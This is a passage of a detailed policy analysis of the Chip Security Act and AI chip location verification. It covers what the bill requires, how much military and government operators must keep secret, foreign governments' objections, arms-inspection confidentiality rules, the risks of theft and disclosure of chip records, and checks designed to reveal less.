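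The bill neither requires nor forbids recording when chips are working. The June 2026 text offered by Huizenga doesn't mention workloads, telemetry or utilization. The closest thing to a limit is a list of things that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to do. The list includes requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip or would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of it. Reading a chip's power draw does neither. The wording also only keeps the section from being read as an order to do these things. It doesn't prohibit Commerce from doing them under another law.

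Other parts of the text make a telemetry rule harder to justify. The required mechanism is meant to show that someone has diverted a chip, and workload data shows this only indirectly. For its record of locations and end users, Commerce may ask companies for "the information needed to maintain the record". Utilization data goes beyond this, so an operator would have a good argument against a demand for it.

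The later stage of the bill is looser. Two years after enactment, and then annually for three more years, Commerce would have to study possible improvements to the mechanisms, including ways of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. Use covers more than location. If Commerce were trying to find out whether a restricted company was using a chip remotely, it could reasonably conclude that it needed to know something about the work the chip was doing, and the bill would let it require the improved mechanisms on chips exported after that. The instruction to prioritize confidentiality at this stage doesn't rule out any kind of data.

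Adding one sentence to the bill, barring Commerce from requiring any data about a chip's workload, power draw or utilization under this section, could settle most of the dispute. Supporters who say the bill is about where chips are, not what they compute, would lose nothing. But the sentence would bind only the government, so a neocloud would still have to send this data if its supplier required it as a condition of sale.

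## What is sensitive for governments and militaries

Governments worry about other governments seeing their chip records, possibly including the one that demands them, whereas companies mostly want to keep theirs from competitors, customers and suppliers. What a government needs to hide depends on who runs the chips. A state may run classified computing itself, an agency may rent part of a commercial cloud, or a national cloud may run on American chips whose records reach an American company or agency.

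### A state's own classified computing

When a state runs the chips itself, the most sensitive fact is often that the site exists. Suppose a chip registry lists 500 AI chips in a building that the defense ministry calls a vehicle depot. A foreign intelligence service that saw the entry would know where to point its satellites. Ping timing alone would do less harm, because it would show only that some chips are in the region.

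The locations of many classified sites are public. The US National Security Agency's data center in Utah, for example, appears on online maps. At such a site, the number and model of the chips matter most, because they indicate what a military could do with them. If a ministry has 100 B200s running at a third of peak speed, it would need more than four years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so it is almost certainly using large models that somebody else trained. With 2,000 B200s it would need about eleven weeks, so it could train its own large model on data no outsider has seen. If the ministry went from 100 chips to 2,000 in a year, it has probably started a program it hasn't announced.

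Governments want this kind of information about each other. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act that Huizenga offered also requires the US Defense Department to report every year on how the Chinese military's rocket force uses AI, including its access to American and allied chips.

A ministry can try to hide a site by buying chips through an obscure company, but an unknown company buying expensive chips for an address where it does no visible business also looks like a smuggler's front. If BIS or the chip maker asks questions, the ministry has to explain itself to a foreign agency or company, or let its front company be treated as a suspect.

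### Sites with no outside connection

Classified computers are often air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to any outside network, so a landmark server can't reach them. Staff could carry a challenge in on a memory stick and carry the signed reply out, and the signature would still prove which chip had answered. But the delay would be too long to show where the chip is. Light in fiber could travel 360 million kilometers and back in an hour, so a reply that takes that long is consistent with a chip anywhere on Earth.

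Trade associations have cited air-gapped data centers as an argument against the bill. The CAIS Action Fund replies that such sites can use on-site audits, or assurances from a US company that it still controls the chips. Under the June text, a company giving those assurances must keep continuous control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. A foreign defense ministry that runs its own classified data center would therefore have to let auditors in or persuade Commerce to accept its own assurances as reliable.

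Auditors would learn far more from visiting a site than from a ping. Besides the inventory, rack map and photographs that Avellar and Grunewald's procedure calls for, they would see the cabling, which shows whether 2,000 chips form one cluster or ten. Empty racks with power already connected would show planned growth. Auditors would also see how the site is guarded, who works there and what else is in the building.

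*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stronger form of inspection for treaties, in which international inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. A camera at the door would also record when staff come and go, so footage of a new night shift would indicate a change in workload even at an air-gapped site that sends out no signals about it.

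An audit has the advantage, for a military host, of being temporary. Rehman, who writes as a non-lawyer, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, since an operator with enough warning can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. Such inspections would be right for catching smugglers, but they would also deprive an honest ministry of the time it needs to secure its secrets.

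An air-gapped site sends no attestations, and without an audit that absence proves little, since idle chips may not send them either. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that even the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

### An agency inside a commercial cloud

Governments also rent cloud computing. Amazon has supplied it to the CIA since 2013, and in 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for contracts worth up to $9 billion. These customers are publicly known, but the machines they use are not. Anyone who identified the machines could watch when they were busy, and that timing is the most sensitive information in this case.

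Intelligence services have long studied the volume and timing of messages they cannot read, a practice called traffic analysis. Chip telemetry allows the same kind of analysis. For example, an agency might rent 400 chips to analyze drone video and normally keep them busy about 30% of the time. If they run at 95% for four nights in a row, an observer can tell that something has changed, but not what the agency is looking at. An exercise or a software test could cause the same burst, so a careful observer would check it against other signs, such as ship movements.

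Cloud records have already revealed a military's increased use of AI during a war. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported, based on internal company data, that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI services in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week of the October 7 attack. These figures became public almost a year later, but a rival intelligence service with live access would have had them during the war.

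None of this would show up in a daily ping, and an agency that rents ordinary machines can hide among a cloud's other tenants. It mainly risks giving itself away, for instance by verifying rented chips from a ministry's own network. An agency can't hide this way in a facility that serves only governments. In 2024 Australia announced a top-secret cloud that Amazon will run in three purpose-built data centers at secret locations. A registry entry for one of these buildings would reveal both its address and its customer, and a count of the chips inside would reveal the size of the program.

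Under the bill's assurance option, Amazon could certify that all the chips are accounted for without disclosing their addresses, because it is headquartered in the United States and would control the chips. But Commerce's power to record locations and end users has no exception for classified customers, so keeping Australia's secret would depend on whether Commerce chose to use that power.

### A national cloud built on American chips

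The existence of a national cloud that serves hospitals, tax offices and universities is usually public knowledge. The sensitive information is the country's total capacity and how fast it is growing, which a single American recipient can work out if it gets the records from every site.

Suppose a government asks for a license to import 20,000 more chips while 6,000 of its last 20,000 are still waiting for power. A US official who has seen the delivery records and the ping log knows that a delay would do the country little harm for now, and can ask for more in return for a quick approval. The official can also tell how much of the government's computing would be affected if the United States cut off repairs or replacements. Better security for the database wouldn't help, because the government is worried about US officials who are authorized to read it.

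Location alone would tell the US little about how the chips are used. But a national cloud that rents out Nvidia chips may well count as a neocloud under Nvidia's November 2026 requirement. It would then also send Nvidia telemetry, unless Nvidia allowed it to switch the telemetry off.

### What foreign governments object to

China has made the most direct complaint about tracking. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with US export limits. The United States had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier. The regulator demanded an explanation and documents about "backdoor safety risks" (Tang, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, 2025). It pointed to calls in Congress for tracking and said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that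 Nvidia could track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It based the summons on China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, and said the purpose was to protect "the network and data security of Chinese users" (Export Compliance Daily, *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips*, 2025).

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. Sixteen months later it made its Fleet Intelligence software mandatory for non-US neoclouds. Operators install the software openly, and Nvidia's guides to it don't describe a way to switch a chip off. So, on the public evidence, the regulator was wrong about a hidden shutdown function, but its worry about location was reasonable.

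*Will your next chip come with a tracker?*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, raises the issue of "data sovereignty" and compares the bill with the Clipper chip, a US government plan of the 1990s for encryption hardware that the authorities could unlock. It also claims that the bill provides for a remote kill switch, but the June text contains no such provision.

Beijing's official statements in 2026 have been mostly about trade. In July the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to adding the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the US defense authorization, citing damage to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). When BIS issued its remote-access rule in November, the foreign ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law on companies in other countries (Xinhua 2026, *U.S.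 chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests" (Global Times 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). Neither ministry mentioned customer data, although the rule leads Malaysian and Singaporean data centers to ask Chinese tenants who owns them.

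Malaysia complains that it has too little information. On December 1, 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Washington expected his officials to enforce US rules when "we don't even know who are importing these chips". He had asked the Americans for a list of importers. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), Malaysia could use the names to track shipments in a public registry. That would affect every importer in Malaysia by publishing information that American export filings keep confidential. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Malaysia would enforce export laws but not accept conditions that kept Chinese companies from investing there.

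Malaysia may also keep its own records. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported in November that the government was considering a law to monitor data centers, including their use of high-performance chips. Under such a law, an operator in Johor might have to report to both the Malaysian government and its American supplier.

European governments have focused on who hosts their data. A document published by the Council of the EU calls technological sovereignty a "strategic imperative" and defines it partly as preserving Europe's ability to choose its own path. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed laws that would keep American cloud providers away from sensitive government data, according to The Next Web's *EU tech sovereignty package*.

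Those drafts set rules about who stores data, but the rules don't cover what the chips report. A French ministry that left Amazon for a French neocloud would keep its files away from an American cloud company, but it might be moving to machines that report to Nvidia every minute.

Allies have acted on similar doubts about American weapons. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have dropped or reconsidered plans to buy the F-35 fighter jet, partly out of concern about US control through the jet's software. Cost was another reason, so the parallel is loose. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade group, calls allies' doubts about US technology unfounded but predicts that Chinese companies would sell their own products as "tracking-free". He also objects that a draft from early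 2026 raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", a phrase that is not in the June text.

### The American reply

The bill's supporters answer that foreign customers have little to fear. The CAIS Action Fund says that companies would hold the location data, agencies would get no real-time feed, and the data would stay with companies "unless there's a problem to report." The June text does not require a live feed, but the last claim is too strong, because Commerce could keep a record of locations and end users. The distinction between company and government also matters less to the French government than to the US government, since the company is American too.

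Supporters have a better argument when they point to what foreign governments would get in return. Without location checks, they say, Washington can only restrict sales to whole regions or accept smuggling, so the checks would let it sell more chips to partners. The June text lends this some support by asking Commerce for recommendations on loosening export rules for countries whose chips carry the security mechanisms. But these are only recommendations, and a government would have to disclose its records before it knew whether the rules would loosen.

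The bill also requires Commerce to explain, when it proposes its rules within 270 days of enactment, how they would work in countries with data privacy laws or data-localization laws (which require certain data to stay in the country), "providing flexibility if such laws require novel or flexible approaches". Commerce could use this provision to let a national regulator keep the detailed records and send Washington only a list of failures. But it could also meet the requirement by doing much less, because the text doesn't guarantee that any record may stay in the country.

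China would be the hardest case. Its Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese company that had lawfully bought American chips could have to choose between breaking Chinese law by answering Commerce and breaking American law by refusing.

### How arms inspectors keep secrets

States have accepted checks on far more sensitive things than data centers, usually by treaty. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe the central difficulty as a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which the openness that proves a state is keeping an agreement may make that state less secure. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover that work. On those assumptions, they judge that states couldn't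 verify rules about data center computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

The two main parts of Scher and Thiergart's plan are narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centers and a separate data center that both sides have checked and trust. The host country would keep a registry of what its chips have done. The other side would pick some of the jobs, and the trusted site would run them again to see whether they match the declaration. Inspectors then wouldn't need to see the secret facility's other work. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

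Location is easier to check. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately. They think remote checks might reveal only a chip's general location, but would need better protection for device keys, because a government has the resources to extract one. Harack and colleagues list a simpler precaution, which is to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites. If the chips have their own building, an inspector can enter it without learning about a nearby submarine base.

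Both papers are written for agreements in which states inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in Utah while American inspectors did the same in Votkinsk. Export controls are one-sided. The June text excludes chips inside the United States, so American officials could count the chips in Malaysia without Malaysian officials having any right to count those in Virginia. A government willing to accept intrusive inspections under a treaty might reasonably refuse them under another country's export law.

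The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows what confidentiality rules can look like. Its inspectors visit military sites and ordinary chemical plants, and an annex to the treaty limits what they may learn and keep:

- inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that still does the job, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance;
- they must take as little confidential information away from the site as possible;
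- the inspecting organization must store information, as far as it can, in a form that doesn't directly identify the facility;
- staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

The convention also lets one state demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice. Under "managed access", the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means about anything it hides. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the evidence for managed access comes mainly from practice exercises.

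These rules would fit an air-gapped data center well. Suppose a site declares 250 racks. The auditor picks 50 at random, staff cover the rest and switch off the screens, and one chip in each chosen rack signs a fresh challenge. If a tenth of the racks were missing or fake, the auditor would have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one. The report could state that all 50 passed without including a rack map or photographs, though the auditor would still know roughly how big the site is. Short notice would also be less of a problem for the host, because staff can cover the racks in hours, while replacing smuggled chips takes much longer.

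The June text has nothing so detailed. The confidentiality provision it borrows from existing export law limits the release of information that Commerce holds, but not what an auditor may collect or photograph.

### Would an exemption protect military sites?

The June text does not exempt military sites. Commerce can waive the requirements only if they unduly burden American competitiveness and its other export powers have failed to deal with competition from foreign chips, and it must notify Congress 30 days in advance. Commerce would more likely spare an ally's defense ministry by using its power to vary the mechanisms by region and party.

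Exempting secret data centers from attestation can reveal them. In 2018 Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists noticed that the Russian service Yandex Maps had blurred more than 300 sites in Israel and Turkey. Anyone who compared the images could see where the sensitive sites were. A list of exempt addresses would likewise reveal secret data centers, and an unlisted exemption would still leave a gap in the totals.

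If a country imports chips through licensed channels and its military runs some of them at sites exempt from checks, someone with the export filings and the check results can subtract the checked chips from the exported ones to estimate how many are at the exempt sites.

| Quarter | Chips exported to the country so far | Chips that answered a ping or passed an audit | Known spares, repairs and transit | Unexplained |
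|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40,000 | 38,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Second | 46,000 | 44,300 | 1,200 | 500 |
| Third | 54,000 | 48,500 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Fourth | 60,000 | 54,500 | 1,500 | 4,000 |

The military apparently added about 3,500 chips in the third quarter. The same gap in the attestation records would appear if smugglers had taken the chips, so BIS would have to ask the government where they are. The government would either confirm the size of the program by saying the military has them, or risk losing its next license by refusing to answer.

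A move from civilian to military use would be even easier to notice. If 2,000 chips in a national cloud stopped responding to pings on the same night and nobody reported a fire or a theft, someone reading the log might conclude that the government had moved them to an air-gapped network. During a crisis, that information could be more useful to an adversary than the chips' location.

Nuclear inspections have a rule for this problem. Under the standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency, a country without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as a submarine reactor. The country doesn't have to share classified knowledge of the military activity with the agency, but it must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material. Australia and Brazil have both started talks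 with the agency about submarines. A similar rule for chips could require a country to declare the number and models of its exempt chips to one recipient, but not their location or use. This would hide the site and the workload from everyone, and the capacity from everyone except the recipient, which under the bill would be the US Commerce Department.

A government could instead obscure the military's share by exempting more chips, such as all those in its weather service and public universities. If 5,000 of 9,000 exempt chips belonged to these civilian bodies, an observer doing the subtraction would learn only that the military has at most 9,000. But a smuggler with university contacts could then steal from a pool of 9,000 unchecked chips, so BIS would have good reason to refuse the wider exemption.

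## Who could obtain the records beyond their intended reader

An operator that is willing to let BIS or Nvidia read its chip records may still object to them because others could obtain them. Critics of the Chip Security Act have raised this concern since the bill first appeared. Hoefer (2025) warned in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a chip-tracking system would become a cybersecurity weakness and could leave a digital footprint that "does more to broadcast sensitive locations than to protect them". Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that attackers could exploit a flaw in the on-chip mechanism to find chips in government, military and business systems.

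Neither writer sets out the whole argument against a central store of chip records. It has four premises:

1. The store brings together facts about operators that used to be scattered.
2. Spies and thieves will want it for that reason.
3. Nobody can protect it completely.
4. If it leaks, the harm falls on operators who obeyed the rules.

All four are at least partly true. Whether they justify not building the store depends on what it would hold that a thief couldn't get elsewhere, who would keep it, and for how long.

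### What a live record adds

BIS already has much of the information in license applications and export filings, and Nvidia has its sales records and Fleet Intelligence data. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. A supporter of location checks can fairly argue that a spy who broke into BIS today would already obtain a lot of information.

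Those files mostly describe the day the chips were sold or shipped. A live location record describes the present.

| Fact about an operator | License and export filings | Live location record |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Approved and shipped quantities, added up over time | Chips responding now, at each site |
| Place | Where the chips were supposed to go | Where they are, including after a move |
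| Who has them | Approved end user at the time of export | Current end user, if somebody keeps the entry up to date |
| Delays and outages | Nothing | The dates when chips first responded, stopped and came back |

No existing government file can supply the information in the last row. Avellar and Grunewald list "near-real-time information" among the advantages of ping checks, and it would help a thief too. A stolen shipping file becomes less useful every time the operator moves or resells a chip, but an intruder with lasting access to a ping system gets updated records with each round of checks.

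A central store of records could also form without any pings. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online BIS platform where companies would upload invoices, purchase orders and waybills for language models to review. They also suggest giving accredited auditors a way to see export filings. Bringing these scattered papers together would make BIS's work much easier, but it would also make the papers much easier to steal.

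### Break-ins

Hackers based in China have already broken into BIS email accounts. In a breach that became public in July 2023, they used a stolen Microsoft key to forge sign-in credentials for Commerce Department accounts, including the Commerce Secretary's, so good security inside BIS would not have kept them out. They took email, and public reports of the breach don't mention the licensing database, but officials' messages about pending licenses could still be valuable to a Chinese buyer.

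Two years later the department's own auditors tested how BIS would respond to an intruder. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) describes how they acted as an attacker already inside three BIS networks. On one network BIS detected nothing, even when the auditors tried to set off its security tools. On the other two BIS noticed the auditors after about nine days, and only because they deliberately did something likely to trigger an alert. The auditors also sent out more than 100,000 made-up records containing passport and Social Security numbers, which BIS discovered four days later while analyzing the incident.

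The test is weak evidence of how hard it is to break in, because the auditors started inside. It shows that BIS would probably have missed a theft of chip records. BIS accepted all 13 recommendations, so its defenses may have improved, but it has had security problems before. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Basic Security Practices Hindered BIS' Continuous Monitoring Program* (2015) found significant deficiencies in how the agency scanned its most important systems for vulnerabilities.

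If the system keeps a year of daily location results, an intruder can copy all of them at once, so the first hour of a break-in may matter more than the days that follow. A year of results for a million chips, at 100 bytes per result, comes to about 36 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. An operator should therefore care at least as much about how long the results are kept as about how quickly the keeper detects a break-in.

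Little money seems to be available for protecting the records. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version a House committee passed in March would require about $12 million in appropriations from 2026 through 2031. That averages $2 million a year for the whole bill, less than half a percent of the budget BIS has requested for 2027. It would not cover even the landmark servers, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If both estimates are about right, companies will have to run most of the system, and many of the records will stay with them.

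Companies get hacked too. In February 2022 hackers broke into Nvidia, took employees' credentials and some of the company's proprietary data, and published part of it. Nvidia has far more money for security than BIS does, but it has since become a more attractive target by collecting telemetry from other companies' data centers.

The Clipper chip is a weaker comparison for the bill than it looks, though O'Grady makes it and AI Frontiers notes that other critics do too. The government planned to keep a copy of every Clipper chip's key, so a thief who stole the keys could have listened to private calls, whereas a ping log contains no keys to anyone's data. The flaw that an AT&T researcher found in Clipper in 1994 let users escape government access while still using the encryption, so the equivalent under the bill would be a smuggler who fools the location check.

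Smugglers could also use a stolen log to identify legitimate operators' chips that stop reporting for days without prompting an inquiry. BIS would take longest to notice the theft of those chips.

Nobody can protect a store of attestation records completely, but the same is true of tax records, which governments collect anyway because they need them. This risk is a good reason to keep fewer attestation records and delete them sooner. It would be a reason to keep none only if the checks caught very few smugglers.

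### People with access

An insider could obtain the records without breaking in, and the 2025 audit found poor password controls at BIS. Staff gave the auditors an administrator password without checking that they were entitled to it. The password worked on many machines, and hundreds of accounts had default or weak passwords.

Insiders at the companies that would supply or keep the records could obtain them. The three men indicted in the Super Micro case included an executive and another senior employee, according to Avellar and Grunewald. If the allegations are true, senior staff at a server maker were working for the smugglers, and such staff might also be able to look up which sites the auditors would visit next.

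Foreign intelligence services also look for people with access. In November 2026 Nvidia opened an investigation into reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang (Associated Press' *Nvidia investigating reports that CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese intelligence* (2026)). The board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets had been compromised or national security harmed, according to CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang*. Huang resigned and returned to the job 11 days later. Nothing public connects the matter to customers' chip records, but it gives a neocloud reason to ask how many people at Nvidia can open its records and whether Nvidia logs each time they do.

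### What export law keeps confidential

Export records have more legal protection than most business information the US government holds. Under the confidentiality clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (*§ 4820. Enforcement* in the U.S. Code), Commerce must withhold license applications, required reports and investigative evidence from the public. The June text of the Chip Security Act extends the clause to the new chip records.

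A freedom-of-information request is therefore the least worrying route, though people tend to think of it first. Anyone can ask a US agency for its records, but the agency may refuse if another law makes them secret. ProPublica's *50 USC App 2411(c)(1)*, part of a project on such refusals, reproduces an older version of the export clause, which agencies have cited. The U.S. Code's *22 USC 6744* similarly protects confidential business information obtained through chemical weapons inspections. A second exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company relying on it has not had to prove that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. BIS would almost certainly refuse a rival's request for a neocloud's ping log.

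The exceptions to the export clause are wider:

- The Commerce Secretary may release information after deciding that this is in the national interest. The clause doesn't require the Secretary to warn the company.
- The chair or the senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can ask for any of it, and Commerce must hand it over. The committee may publish confidential material only if the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.
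- The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, can see it too.
- Officials must pass information relevant to enforcement to the other agencies that enforce export law, and they may share it case by case with agencies that don't.

An operator would have trouble challenging a national-interest release, because export law is exempt from the statute that companies normally use to contest an agency's decision in court, and the June text extends that exemption to the chip rules. The congressional exception could also come into use, since a committee investigating chip sales could well want to see where the chips went. Two House committees interviewed Huang on December 1, 2026, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

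Under the previous export law, the Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that the confidentiality rule was meant to protect trade information from the public, not from other federal agencies, so Commerce could share it with law enforcement and intelligence agencies. A data center in Johor should assume that American intelligence agencies can find out whatever BIS knows about it.

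The clause's sharing rules mention only federal agencies, so they give no procedure for sharing records with allied governments. Malaysia, for example, has asked for a list of chip importers, which it might then publish. Washington could make confidentiality a condition of sharing, but it would have to rely on Malaysia to honor that condition.

The largest gap is reuse for another purpose, because the clause limits who may see the records but hardly limits what those people may do with them. A trade negotiator could use information about a country's idle chips as leverage without breaking any confidentiality rule. The June text also covers more than missing chips. It would have Commerce study improvements that would help "identify and monitor smuggling intermediaries", which could mean watching distributors and resellers generally. Census records have stricter protection. The sharing rules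 in the export clause make an exception for census and tax records, which have their own laws, and the Census Bureau may use people's answers only for statistics. Congress could write a similar limit for chip locations, though BIS would probably object that the same records help it enforce its remote-access rule.

### When a chip maker or auditor keeps the records

The export clause restrains the government, so it does little to protect records that stay with Nvidia or an auditor. For those records, an operator relies mainly on its contract. Trade secret law also lets the operator sue anyone who steals or misuses the information, if the operator took reasonable steps to keep it secret. A specific federal statute makes it a crime for federal employees to leak a company's confidential data, whereas an auditor's employee who did the same might only lose a job and face a lawsuit.

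Export law lets the Commerce Department require records from anyone subject to it and subpoena them, so officials could obtain the log even if Nvidia kept it. Supporters of the bill, including the CAIS Action Fund, see private record-keeping as a safeguard against government surveillance, and the Heritage Foundation says companies would only have to detect and report possible diversions. Private record-keeping does offer some protection because officials would have to request the log. Requests leave a paper trail and usually concern a particular case, whereas officials with direct access could browse the records.

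Opponents in private lawsuits could also obtain the records. If a landlord sues a neocloud for leaving a building early and they dispute when the chips moved, the landlord's lawyers can subpoena the chip maker for the ping log. A US court can limit the request or restrict the log to the lawyers, but it will weigh the neocloud's interest in secrecy against the landlord's need for evidence, and will sometimes side with the landlord.

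Landmark servers have to be fairly near the chips they check, so many will be in third countries, where local courts and police can demand any data on them. The system may also rely on another company's servers. Transformer reports that a demonstration on H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud, which would let Google see the traffic too.

CSET prefers that an independent auditor run the servers. An auditor would have less reason than a chip maker to exploit the data commercially, but it would also be a smaller company with less to spend on security. The legal status of its records could depend on the wording of its contract. Freedom-of-information law doesn't cover a private company's own files, but it does cover records that a contractor manages for an agency. An auditor that keeps the log for BIS could therefore hold government records, subject to the export clause's protections and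 exceptions, while one that keeps it for chip makers would hold private records.

### Trading on the records

Spies and rivals would want the records for what they say about a company. Traders would want them because they say it early. Take the operator from the section on cluster size, which had announced an 8,000-chip cluster for March and had only 2,000 chips running at the end of April. Suppose that it is a neocloud listed in New York, and that it has led investors to expect revenue of $100 million for the quarter from April to June. At $2.50 an hour, 6,000 idle chips cost it

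6,000 × $2.50 × 24 = $360,000 a day

which is about $20 million over eight weeks, a fifth of the expected revenue. Ordinary shareholders may not learn this until the company reports its results in August, unless it warns them sooner. Someone who saw the ping log in April could borrow $10 million of the shares and sell them. If the price fell 15% on the news, buying the shares back would leave a profit of about $1.5 million, minus costs.

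The trade works in the other direction when growth is faster than expected, and either version can lose money. Chips that send no attestations may still be running behind a broken connection, or the share price may already reflect the change in growth. Even so, a trader who is right somewhat more often than others can make money over many trades, and a complete log would offer a trade on every listed neocloud every quarter.

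A log of all exported chips could be worth more to a trader than a log of any single company's chips. If the proportion of delivered chips that had not started responding rose from 5% to 15% across Asia, buyers would probably order fewer chips the next quarter, and Nvidia's share price would fall. A large bet against Nvidia would also be easier to hide than one against a neocloud, because so many people trade Nvidia shares.

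In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's system for company filings, and copied earnings results that companies had submitted but not yet published. In 2019 the commission accused traders of using those results to make at least $4.1 million. Chip records would be harder for traders to interpret than earnings results, but they would be available much earlier.

US law already forbids most trading on this information. An employee of Nvidia, BIS or an auditor who trades on what the records show about a neocloud breaches a duty of confidence, and a 2012 law makes clear that federal employees and members of Congress are not exempt. Violations are hard to detect, because hundreds of people might be able to open the log and a well-timed sale looks like luck unless somebody can show that the seller had read it. However, an analyst who estimated the size of the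 same fleet by renting machines and counting how often the same ones came up again could legally trade on the result.

Nobody publishes a price for chip location data, but SemiAnalysis already sells its data center model. A record holder could be tempted to sell a better product, such as a monthly index of rented chips running in each country. Removing the names would not protect a neocloud that owns most of the chips in its country, because the country's total would mostly reflect its own chips. An operator would want its contract to forbid selling the records or totals drawn from them.

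### Who pays for a leak

The claim that the harm falls on operators who obeyed the rules is the strongest of the four. A smuggled chip appears in the log as a gap, or at a false location if the smuggler has fooled the check, so someone who steals the log learns little about the smuggler. Almost everything else in the log is accurate information about people who complied. Hoefer similarly objects that legitimate companies would pay for tracking systems and report false alarms while sophisticated smugglers carried on.

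Compliant operators also benefit if location checks persuade Washington to approve more sales, but the companies that benefit most aren't the ones a leak would harm most. A neocloud with two rented data halls and one big customer could lose that customer if the log leaked, and it would gain less from easier exports than a large cloud company with well-known campuses, which would lose very little from a leak.

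The June text doesn't require anyone to tell an operator that its records have leaked, and it provides no compensation. Listed American companies must tell investors about cybersecurity incidents that are important to their own business, but a theft that badly hurt a small neocloud might be too minor for Nvidia to report. A duty to notify affected operators within days would be easy to add. An operator that quickly learned its ping log had been stolen could put more guards on the site, or announce any delay it revealed before anyone had time to trade on it.

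## Ways to verify chips while revealing less

An honest operator gains most from a check that collects less, because records that don't exist can't be stolen. A location check only needs to establish that a chip, or each chip in a declared set, is inside its approved region, which might be one country or everywhere outside a list of prohibited ones. The June 2026 text that Huizenga offered requires even less, only that its mechanisms show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip "to destinations of concern".

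To verify a chip's location, the verifier needs to know that a genuine chip answered, that the answer is fresh, and that the chip was inside the region at the time. It doesn't need the chip's serial number, its distance in kilometers, its network address or the number of other chips in the building. An ordinary ping check collects most of these because one signed reply reveals the chip's identity, timing and address. Most methods that reveal less separate these facts, and most also weaken enforcement to some degree.

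### A yes or no in place of a distance

Ruling out one country is much easier than locating a chip anywhere in the world. In an example from IAPS, a chip in Tokyo exchanges messages with a landmark server in Osaka, and the one-way time is 4.665 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fiber, the chip can be at most 933 kilometers from Osaka, and the nearest point in China is slightly farther away than that. A chip in Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which allows 4,848 kilometers, so the server can't rule out China. (The smaller circle does reach North Korea, but IAPS thought it very unlikely that a chip there could reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds.)

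The regulator needs only the result of one comparison. The chip passes if

*D* < *R*

where *D* is its greatest possible distance from the landmark server and *R* is the distance from that server to the nearest prohibited place. The server can make the comparison, report a pass and delete the time. Whoever receives the report, or steals it, learns nothing more about where the chip is. The company that runs the server still sees the time and the network address. IAPS estimated that several dozen landmark servers at most would cover the world for this purpose.

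Nvidia's software may already be able to indicate which country a chip is in, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Decoder. But the Fleet Intelligence inventory report gives auditors each machine's city and coordinates, far more than they need to confirm that it isn't in China.

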